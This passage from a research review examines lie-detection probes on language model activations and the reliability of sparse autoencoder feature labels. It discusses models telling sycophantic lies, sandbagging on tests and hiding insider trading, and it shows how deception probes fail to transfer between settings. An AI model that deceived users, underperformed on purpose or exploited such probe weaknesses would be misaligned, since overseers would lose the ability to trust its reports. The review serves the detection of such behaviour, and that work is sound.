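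These results are strong evidence that most of the probes respond to obedience as well as truth, or instead of it. Von Klinski and colleagues also think the three properties at least partly explain why probes fail under a shared persona. I am less certain of this, because the probe with the lowest compliance score (0.032) had the highest score of any earlier probe under a shared persona (0.901). Perhaps breaking a rule about brackets and stepping out of character affect a model's activations differently.

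### The repaired probe

Von Klinski and colleagues also built a new probe, the last one in the table. They started from the probe trained on true and false statements in chat format, including negated ones, and added examples in which truth conflicts with obedience. In one, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labeled "Yes" as "honest", although the models gave more than 99% of the probability to the instructed answer.

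The true answer is usually the likelier one in the ordinary statements, but always the less likely one in the added examples. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore be right about most of the ordinary statements and wrong about the added examples, so only a probe that tracks something closer to truth can fit both. Mixing allies with rivals had the same effect on the probe for the secret bit.

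The probe scored 0.976 under a shared persona, up from 0.607 for an earlier version. Most of the gain came from reading activations at the token that ends the model's turn instead of at the last word of a statement, which raised the score to 0.898. Putting the statements in chat format made little difference, and the added examples brought the rest of the gain. Their main effect was on compliance, where the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

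The three perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the training data to rule out confounders they had already identified, and they say the scores should not be surprising. The persona questions are a better test, since the training data contained no flat-earthers or astronomers, though these questions also set truth against likelihood and obedience. Results on the other two models were mixed. Under a shared persona, the probe averaged 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B but 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, where it scored only 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard.

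A probe that passes the three tests may also still be vulnerable to confounders that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 under a shared persona. Something other than these three properties, at least as the tests measure them, must have reversed the probe, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

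### Whose belief should a lie probe track?

All of these scores depend on a definition of lying. Lying usually means stating something you believe is false, but it is unclear whose belief counts when a model plays a part. Von Klinski and colleagues use the belief of the default assistant, meaning what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They measured this by asking each question five times under the assistant instruction. On this definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it denies the Moon landing, even though the character would be sincere.

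Scoring probes against truth has a practical basis, because a reader meets the same falsehood whether or not the model was playing a part. But a probe that scores badly on truth may be tracking what the persona believes. Under a shared persona, every true answer contradicts the persona's belief, so a probe's AUROC for that belief is one minus its AUROC for truth. The "Did you lie?" probe that scored 0.171 for truth on Gemma 4 therefore scored 0.829 for the persona's belief. This makes some sense, because the follow-up question in effect asks the conspiracy theorist whether he lied, and he would consider it a lie to say that the moon landing was real.

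This explanation doesn't easily account for Nora. She believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the same probe tracked the correct arithmetic rather than her belief. One possible reason is that the instruction about Nora only describes a private opinion, while the one about the conspiracy theorist gives the model a role to act out. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the conspiracy theorist's replies, like Nora's, may agree or disagree with his views. If the probe then tracked the truth about the Moon, it probably tracks a character's beliefs only when the model is acting as that character.

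Researchers disagree about whether a probe should fire on falsehoods that a model writes in character. Parrack and colleagues, cited by Natarajan and colleagues, counted it as a fault that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a fault when a probe fails to flag a false claim in role-play. If a novelist asks for a speech by a flat-earther, a probe that fires is wrong by Parrack's standard and right by Von Klinski's. Von Klinski's standard is better for an assistant that gives medical advice, since a patient could act on what the model recommends while playing a "medieval physician". Parrack's is better for a developer checking whether a model is deceiving its users, because the novelist knows that the speech is false.

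*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset further from the default assistant, in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers label a *true* statement as the lie in this dataset because it is not what the user asked for, so a perfect truth probe would score zero. One has to check which answers the researchers labelled as lies before concluding from a low score that a probe is broken.

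The persona dataset can't separate the default assistant's belief from the truth either, because Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly. Its beliefs match the truth on all the remaining questions, which is the aliasing problem again. Separating the two would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. For example, if it believed the legend about the hooves of equestrian statues, a probe for its belief should score the legend as honest, while a probe for truth should score it as false.

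### One direction, several or none?

A probe that detects one kind of lie can fail on another, which suggests that lying isn't a single direction in a model's activations. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, and did no better on a dataset of pretended dishonesty.

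Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions are general, some work for several kinds of truth, and some work for only one. To isolate them, they fitted a probe to all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the kind of truth. After removing the directions that several kinds shared, they still found some that worked for one kind and were near chance on the rest.

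A single direction can separate true from false on every dataset even if the model has no general notion of truth. Suppose that two numbers describe a model's activations. For factual statements, the first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is always zero. For sycophantic answers, the second number encodes truth in the same way and the first is always zero. A probe trained only on factual statements gives every sycophantic answer the same score, so its AUROC on those answers is 0.5. A probe that adds the two numbers classifies both kinds of statement correctly, even though the model represents their truth separately.

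Interventions by Ying and colleagues support the same conclusion. They pushed the activations of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along each direction and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. Most of the specific directions raised the ratio, by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the model uses the specific directions, and that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. The effects are small, though, and the test questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from facts.

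Tuning Llama 3.3's underlying model to act as an assistant may have made it represent the kinds of truth less similarly. Probes trained on the factual kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the tuning and 0.62 after it.

Kumar makes the stronger claim that the idea of a single deception direction is "decisively rejected". Part of the evidence is that probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 using only the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and at least 0.90 using five components. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and Kumar's scored 0.998 or more on the same data. So one direction is enough for this dataset, though it isn't the first principal component.

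The transfer results are better evidence. On Gemma 3 27B, Kumar's probe for deceptive instructions scored 1.000 on new examples of the same kind, 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on MASK, where the model contradicts its own belief. Refitting the probes at the best layer for the target did not help on average. At least for probes trained in the usual way, a direction for one kind of deception can be useless or reversed on another.

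Kumar also reports finding no statistically significant deception directions, even within a single dataset, but I don't think the test could have found any. It subtracts the honest activations from the deceptive ones, flips the signs of these differences at random, and checks whether the real differences vary more along some direction than the flipped ones do. Variation depends on squares, and a number and its negative have the same square. So even if deception shifted the activations by exactly the same amount in the same direction every time, the real differences would not vary more than the flipped ones. In Kumar's results, the variation of the real data was between 0.80 and 1.00 times the significance threshold in every case, as one would expect if the test can never find a direction.

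### Attempts at better transfer

More complicated probes have not solved the problem. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried six kinds of probe on four kinds of lie told by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. None of the six beat chance on average, with average AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.48. When they instead fitted a probe to half of each test set and scored it on the other half, the average was 0.93. The activations therefore contain something that separates lies from honest answers in each set, but it may be specific to that set.

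The worst results came from cases where the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous. The standard linear probe scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at the other, almost completely reversed. Safety training encourages such denials, so the probe may have detected obedience rather than honesty, as most of the earlier probes did in the bracket test. Moustafa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

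Another approach limits what a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations from role-played lies into 100 principal components. They used a language model to rate, from the examples at both ends of each component, whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated components improved it from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that hid insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Choosing components using labelled sandbagging examples gave 0.832, so the language model's ratings left out most of the useful ones. These results come from a single model and a single source of training lies.

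Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used personas to choose the directions. They had a small Llama model answer questions as various honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and averaged the activations for each character. Probes that read only the three main directions along which these characters differed transferred better for most pairs of datasets. They sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on, as one would expect if they could no longer use its shortcuts.

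More varied training data also helps, though perhaps less than it seems to. Kumar asked models to answer in different styles, such as a pirate's or a sarcastic person's. On the largest model, the standard probe averaged 0.485 over the eight styles. A probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. But this probe also used a different layer, where a standard probe already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, so most of the improvement did not come from the new training data.

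Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching each probe to a kind of deception rather than using one universal probe. Over ten datasets, probes built with the usual instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset gave 0.797, but that choice was based on scores from the same test data, which favours lucky results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of this gain is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance. A developer looking for unanticipated lies would not know which probe to choose.

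## Do the labels given to automatically found features fit them?

Researchers name a lie probe before training it, but they label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training. A bad label therefore cannot cause the SAE to learn a confounder. However, each label is based on a handful of examples that a person or program selected and read, and it can sound right while describing the feature poorly.

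### From examples to a score

To label a feature, a program collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and a person or a language model summarizes them in a short description, such as "days of the week". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

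*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two dominant scoring systems. In OpenAI's, from 2023, GPT-4 is given only the feature's description and estimates the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between its estimates and the real activations, so 1 is a perfect match. Delphi, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2024, uses the easier task of identifying which passages activate the feature at all. This change and a switch to open-source models made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

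A description also depends on the words available. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) examined an image network using an older method that picks each neuron's label from a fixed list, here of 1,105 concepts. The method had labelled one neuron "bullring". When concepts could be combined with "and", "or" and "not", the best description also covered tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields. The neuron responded to sports fields in general, so its activation on a tennis court was not an error. Another neuron responded to vertical rails, which were not on the list, and was described as "cradle or autobus or fire escape". A language model can write "vertical rails", but only if the examples it is given make the rails stand out.

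### Song titles, dates and briefcases

Taking examples from a different collection of text can change the label completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

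To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction in the model's activation space, but in only 14% of sets chosen at random. The patterns found for neurons therefore may not show that the neurons had meanings. Across the four collections, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns.

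Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and have something in common, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. The annotators may also sometimes have seen patterns that weren't there.

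Training chooses an SAE's directions to rebuild the model's activations, so they aren't random, but clear patterns in them still don't prove that the model learned a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found seemingly interpretable features in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

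### What a high score can miss

Scoring is supposed to catch bad labels, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 of the labels had scored at least 0.8. For each of 300 of these high-scoring labels, the researchers had another language model write sentences containing words or phrases that fit the label. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether what activated it fit the label.

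On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and 50% of the inputs they fired on fit the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, but it missed one about shopping on Thursday and fired on one about Philadelphia. Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores did not fit better (the correlation was −0.1), but all of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

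The reason is that OpenAI's system tested each label on only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but it correctly predicts the five strong passages, which all contain "2000". It can lose points only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the bad label will almost always get a perfect score.

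Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested. A neuron labelled "years" should help the model complete "The year after 2023 is", so replacing the neuron's activation with its activation for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so short labels may fit SAE features better, but a scoring method with this weakness would miss labelling errors for both. Newer methods are designed to measure the errors that OpenAI's system missed. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a label on how much of the feature's activity it covers and on whether it excludes inputs just outside the boundary. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A label with 100% coverage and 20% rejection would get 33%, compared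 with 60% from an ordinary average. On 100 features, the paper's labelling system scored 91.4% and an earlier one, SAGE, scored 78.3%.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests the feature instead of the label. It collects 15 passages that activate a feature, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of the new passages also activate the feature. Some features with an obvious pattern in their top examples activated on the new passages only some of the time or rarely. In early trials, also showing the language model the feature's automatic label made its new passages less likely to activate the feature, perhaps because the label led it away from whatever the feature was responding to.

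Many researchers still use simpler scores. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the passages that most activate a feature, then describes the feature and gives a score. The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's, which is useful, but passages chosen because they activate the feature cannot reveal inputs where it should fire but doesn't.

### The search for a reasoning feature

A wrong label matters more when it names something as important as reasoning. Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent this process. They usually pick the features whose activity differs most between text with such steps and text without them. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method could easily pick a feature that just detects one of those words.

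Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It does not fire on other text that merely contains words and phrases common in reasoning.
- It responds in the same way when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words but keeps the logic.

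The main experiments covered 14 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. One collection held worked solutions to difficult maths problems, and the other held answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. Ordinary text came from the Pile, a large public collection.

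To find candidates, the researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in every 64-token passage. They then calculated Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages for reasoning and ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation. In each configuration, they kept the 100 features with the largest *d*. Each group's average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is medium to large by convention.

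Anyone who picks the best of 16,384 features will pick some that scored well only by chance. To address this, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives each feature a synthetic twin that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the property being predicted, and selects only features that clearly outperform their twins. Of the 512 most active features in a small model, 129 were selected as useful for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Ma and colleagues used a strict correction for the number of features tested, so chance is unlikely to explain their candidates. But no such correction can rule out a confounder such as the word "wait", which really is more common in reasoning.

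### Three words in the wrong place

To test the second criterion, the researchers inserted words into ordinary text. For each candidate feature, they found the words that activated it most in the reasoning collection. They put three of these words into 64-token passages from the Pile, at the start, scattered throughout, or in place of other words. They also tried inserting short phrases, and words along with their usual context. They took the largest effect from any of these methods as the feature's result.

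| Effect of inserting words | Cohen's *d* | Features out of 1,400 | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration showed at least a small effect. If the activations follow a bell curve, a small effect (*d* = 0.2) means that the average altered passage activates the feature more strongly than just 58% of unaltered passages do. For a large effect (*d* = 0.8), it is 79%. Large effects, which 44% of the candidates showed, are much better evidence that a feature detects words.

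For one layer of the larger Gemma model, Ma and colleagues also report the activations themselves. The mean across features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after a few words were inserted and 558 on reasoning text. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertions moved the median less than halfway to its level on reasoning text. The high mean therefore probably reflects a minority of very active features. In this configuration, 55 of 100 candidates resisted the insertions, more than in any other.

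The results also depended on the model. In the older Gemma 2 models, inserted words had a large effect on at most 8% of candidates. From this result alone, one might have concluded that those models had many good candidates for reasoning features.

### Tourists, temples and stickers

The 364 features that resisted the insertions might have responded to reasoning, or to a pattern more complicated than a few words. The researchers took up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all, and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. Gemini read the passages that activated each feature most and proposed what pattern the feature might be detecting. It then wrote passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and reworded the original reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning.

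A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning passage did. A rewritten passage counted if it activated the feature less than 5% as strongly as that same reasoning passage. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

One feature was highly active on text like "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", from a problem about a girl giving away stickers. Gemini proposed that it detected a first-person style with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature fired strongly on a passage written in that style about someone stocking a break room with coffee. It did not fire when Gemini rewrote the sticker problem as a plain statement that Jane starts with 7 stickers, gives away 4 and has the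 difference left. Another feature fired on directions for tourists who "first need to" cross a jungle to reach a temple.

None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 features that the researchers tested in three further models, including the two Gemma 2 models. Gemini also gave the final verdicts, and its confidence was high for 236 of the 248.

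A feature that represents horses can still fire by mistake on donkeys, so a few counterexamples don't prove that a feature's name is wrong. The evidence for a naming error here is that another description, such as "first-person planning style", predicted in advance both the false alarms and the misses. This evidence would be stronger if the same search had failed to find counterexamples for features whose names nobody disputes, since a persistent enough search might find them for any label.

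The verdicts also depend on a strict idea of reasoning. Working out how to reach a temple takes some reasoning, even if reading the directions doesn't. The rewritten sticker problem keeps the arithmetic but drops the narration of someone working through it, so a researcher who wanted a feature for "working through a problem aloud" might count not firing on it as correct. The third criterion rules out such a feature because it requires a feature to follow the logic regardless of style.

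Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. A model could represent reasoning across many features, or in a form that no single direction captures. A feature might also respond partly to reasoning and partly to style.

They also ran a small test of whether the features affect reasoning. They added each of the three highest-ranked features from one layer of the larger Gemma model to the model's activations, at twice the feature's maximum strength. Accuracy on a maths competition went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% for the three features, and accuracy on difficult science questions went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Some of these drops are large, although the paper's abstract calls the changes minimal. Even the large drops don't show that the features take part in reasoning, because adding a feature this strongly could simply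 disrupt the model. The researchers do not regard this kind of test as a reliable sign of what a feature encodes.

### Why sparsity can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might pick up the word "wait" and lose the reasoning around it. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**

The first part is a fixed cue, such as "wait", with strength *a* and constant direction **v**₁. The second is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is represented by a random vector **g**, spread evenly over *n* other dimensions, with overall strength *b*. To favor the SAE, they assume that it already has a feature for the cue and one for each of the *n* dimensions, all at right angles to each other. The SAE could therefore reconstruct **h** perfectly if sparsity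 didn't matter.

But the SAE has to choose feature activations **z** that minimise

‖**h** − W**z**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, where the columns of W are the features' directions. The second term penalizes activity, with weight λ. Because the directions are at right angles, we can find the best value for each feature separately. It is the component of **h** along that feature's direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2 in magnitude.

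Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5. Each component then loses 0.25, so the cue goes from 1 to 0.75. The varied part starts with the same overall strength, but spread across many components. In 16 dimensions, a typical component is 1/√16 = 0.25, and about two-thirds of the components are smaller than that and become zero. In 100 dimensions, a typical component is 0.1, and almost all the components become zero.

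The paper proves a limit on how much of the varied part's energy (the sum of its squared components) survives on average:

surviving energy ≤ *b*² × 2φ(*u*)/*u*, where *u* = λ√*n*/(2*b*)

Here φ(*u*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*. In 16 dimensions, *u* is 1 and the limit is 0.48. In 100 dimensions, *u* is 2.5 and the limit is 0.014. The exact averages, from an earlier step of the proof, are lower, at about 0.15 and 0.002. The cue's 0.75 is a strength, so its surviving energy is 0.75², or 0.56.

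The paper proves a similar limit for SAEs that have no such penalty and instead keep only the *K* largest components. If such an SAE keeps 10 components and the varied part has 1,000 dimensions, it retains at most 17% of that part's energy.

However, the calculation assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common. An SAE would keep a fixed direction for reasoning as easily as it keeps "wait", and if there is no such direction, no single feature could represent reasoning even without a sparsity penalty. The proof therefore shows how an SAE could lose reasoning that is spread over many dimensions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread out this way. Ma and colleagues present the model as a simplified motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

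### Features with holes

Sparsity can also spoil a feature for a much simpler concept. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with two directions at right angles, one for "starts with s" and one for the word itself, each at strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction would need both, for a total activation of 2. But it could instead learn a "short" feature that points halfway between the two and reconstructs the same activation alone, at strength √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours this solution. The "starts with s" feature then fires on "snake" and "sugar", but not on "short".

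As Zhang and colleagues define it, feature absorption occurs when the feature for a broad concept fails to fire on part of a narrower concept inside it. For instance, a "horse" feature might not fire on racehorses because the SAE has a separate feature for them.

A researcher reading the top examples of the "starts with s" feature would see only words that start with "s" and could not tell that "short" was missing. A sensitivity test might not reveal the gap either, because a language model writes the test passages to resemble the existing examples. The feature's failure to fire on "short" is an error in the SAE, since the activations of the model under study still contain the "starts with s" direction.

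### Features with mixtures

Someone training an SAE has to choose L0, the average number of features active at once. Researchers usually treat this choice as a trade-off, since fewer active features are easier to interpret but reconstruct the activations less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that a wrong one changes what the features mean.

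They tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. The smallest example had five features, with two active on average. The first tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, matching that average, recovered all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer and mixed some of the first feature into each of the other four. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it. They suggest that a feature for French poetry in a real model could pick up a meaningless negative amount of a Harry Potter feature in the same way.

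A larger example had 50 true features, with 11 active on average. When L0 was 5, every feature the SAE learned was impure, whereas at an L0 of 18 it still learned many features correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than one the researchers built from the true features (4.88). An SAE with too few active features can reduce its error by combining true features that often occur together into one. Researchers commonly choose between SAEs by reconstruction error, which here would lead them to reject the correct one.

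The effect resembles interference inside a language model, but here the true directions did not overlap. If a "horse" feature fired on a saddle, the model might still represent horses and saddles separately, and the SAE might be mixing them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

### What defenders of SAEs answer

These faults may be repairable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find a better L0 without knowing the true features. A feature that has picked up parts of others points in a direction more like theirs, so the method looks for the L0 that minimizes the average similarity between all pairs of features. In their artificial examples, this gave the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, a real language model, it gave the L0 at which small numbers of features best identified known concepts. These results are encouraging, but the artificial examples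 guaranteed that each concept had a single direction, and nobody knows how often that holds in real models.

Defenders also have an answer to the charge that SAE features are arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gerasimov and colleagues later found that these unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie within small groups of dimensions that do recur from one SAE to the next. The SAEs may therefore find the same groups of dimensions but divide them into different features. But each label describes a single feature, so this defends the SAEs better than it defends the labels.

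Ghosh and colleagues found that SAE features become more reproducible with more training data. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the scores for automatic labels did not rise steadily with more data, and in several cases labels for the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. A label can evidently score well on a feature that training on more data would not have produced.

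A third defence is that a feature can be useful even if its label is wrong. Ma and colleagues accept this, pointing to features that predict and influence whether a model refuses a request but also correlate with particular refusal phrases. A developer could use such a feature to make refusals more or less common without knowing whether it represents refusal or the words "I can't help with that". The label matters once she expects the feature to fire on refusals in unfamiliar words.

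Finally, a model may represent a concept with a group of features instead of a single one. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking at the inputs on which several features are active together. A feature for manes and a feature for long faces might together pick out horses better than either does alone. This approach could find concepts that a search through single features misses, and the reasoning study doesn't rule this out. But an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and some will fit almost any short list of examples by chance.

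## How should a name be tested before it is trusted?

Some pair of features will fit almost any short list of examples, so a good fit is only a reason to begin testing. A researcher can combine the tests from the earlier cases into one procedure. She lists rival names, finds inputs for which they make different predictions, and checks which name best predicts the feature's responses and effects.

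Suppose an SAE feature in a language model is most active on "Oh great, another meeting" and "Lovely, the printer's broken again", and a program names it "sarcasm". (The feature and its results are invented.)

### Rival names for a "sarcasm" feature

The researcher first writes down what the examples share besides sarcasm. They contain stock phrases such as "oh great", they are complaints, and they pair a kind word with a bad event. The speakers also say something they don't mean, as in a polite lie. She defines sarcasm as mocking someone or something by saying what one plainly doesn't mean. With a vaguer definition, she could explain away almost any result.

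She also decides in advance what counts as passing, as an auditor does in Quigley and Maynard's framework. A name passes if the feature fires on at least 75% of the examples in every group that fits the name and at most 10% of the examples in every group that doesn't. She then collects 100 examples of each kind.

| Kind of remark | Example | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic praise, stock phrase | "Oh great, another delay." | 94 |
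| Sarcastic praise, no stock phrase | "Nine hours at the gate. What a considerate airline." | 81 |
| Sincere, stock phrase | "Oh great, you found the tickets!" | 7 |
| Sincere complaint | "We waited nine hours and nobody apologised." | 3 |
| Sincere praise after bad news | "You lost, but you played beautifully." | 9 |
| Polite lie | "She hated the scarf but told him it was lovely." | 5 |
| Sarcasm without praise | "Did you want a medal for that?" | 8 |

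All the rival names fail, because a detector of stock phrases would also fire on sincere ones and a detector of complaints would also fire on plain complaints. The name "sarcasm" fails too, because the feature fires on only 8 of the 100 sarcastic remarks that contain no praise. The researcher narrows the name to "sarcastic praise", which fits the results in every row. Because she chose this name after seeing the results, she has to test it again on new examples. If the feature had fired on 90 of the sincere stock phrases, she would have dropped "sarcasm" altogether.

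The exceptions may be the model's mistakes. If the model answers "Oh great, you found the tickets!" with an apology for the trouble, it has probably mistaken a sincere remark for sarcasm. If it answers with congratulations, the name may still be slightly wrong, or later layers may have corrected the mistake. She can also ask the model whether the remark about the medal is sarcastic. If it answers yes, it detects that kind of sarcasm by another route, and this feature responds to a narrower range of sarcasm.

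### Why random inputs miss look-alikes

Suppose she had tested the feature on random text, in which sincere remarks with a stock phrase make up one input in 1,000. The chance that 200 random inputs contain none of them is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

So even if the feature fired on every such remark, she would have an 82% chance of missing the problem. She would need about 3,000 random inputs to reduce that chance to 5%, and about 100,000 to collect 100 such remarks. Writing the remarks or searching for them would be much less work.

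*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a program labelled a mammal feature "animal". The program had oversampled words that activated the feature, so its data contained many mammals but few other animals, and therefore little evidence that the feature did not activate on those other animals.

A program can also find some look-alikes automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 passages that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, and on 50 random passages that don't. It also uses up to 50 "harder negatives", passages where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. For "sarcasm", these might be passages that activate a feature for polite lies. Harder negatives can show that a description is too broad, but they cannot reveal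 a misfire, because they are chosen so that the feature does not fire on them. Misfires can only appear among the activating passages, so it helps to include passages that activate the feature weakly.

### What each kind of test can rule out

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis about what the feature does. It points out that a feature may predict sentiment, help steer it, or take part in the model's own decision about it, and that each claim needs a different test. The table applies the main kinds of test to the sarcasm example.

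| Test | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The name fits only the examples that suggested it | Anything that accompanies sarcasm throughout the collection, such as forum slang |
| Minimal pairs, which differ in one respect | Anything both members share, such as topic | Anything else that the edit changed |
| Crossed factors | Each rival that the researcher varied independently of sarcasm | Rivals that she did not vary |
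| Paraphrase | Particular words | Anything the paraphrase preserves, such as the complaint |
| Intervention | The state has no effect on the output | Rivals that predict the same effect |
| Untrained network | The score would be as good without training | Confounders that the trained model learned |

Changing only the context makes good minimal pairs for sarcasm. "Great job" is sarcastic after "He dropped the cake" and sincere after "He won first prize". If the feature's activation at the word "job" differs between the two, the words "great job" cannot explain the difference. The accident still could, so the researcher also needs sincere praise after bad news. Crossing the two factors, sarcasm and bad news, fills in such missing combinations. Devbunova used crossing to separate a prompt's purpose from its format, but this did not control for the source of the prompts.

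Failing a paraphrase test counts against only some names. According to the survey, a feature for a particular word need not keep firing when the words change. A careless paraphrase can also remove the concept being tested, as when "The airline behaved considerately" keeps the literal meaning of the sarcastic remark but loses the sarcasm. The reverse test inserts the words suspected of triggering the feature into ordinary text, as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning features.

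Heap and colleagues found that SAE features can seem interpretable even in a model with random weights, which is why the untrained-network test matters. The survey distinguishes randomising parts of the SAE from randomising the model under study, because each checks for a different source of apparent meaning.

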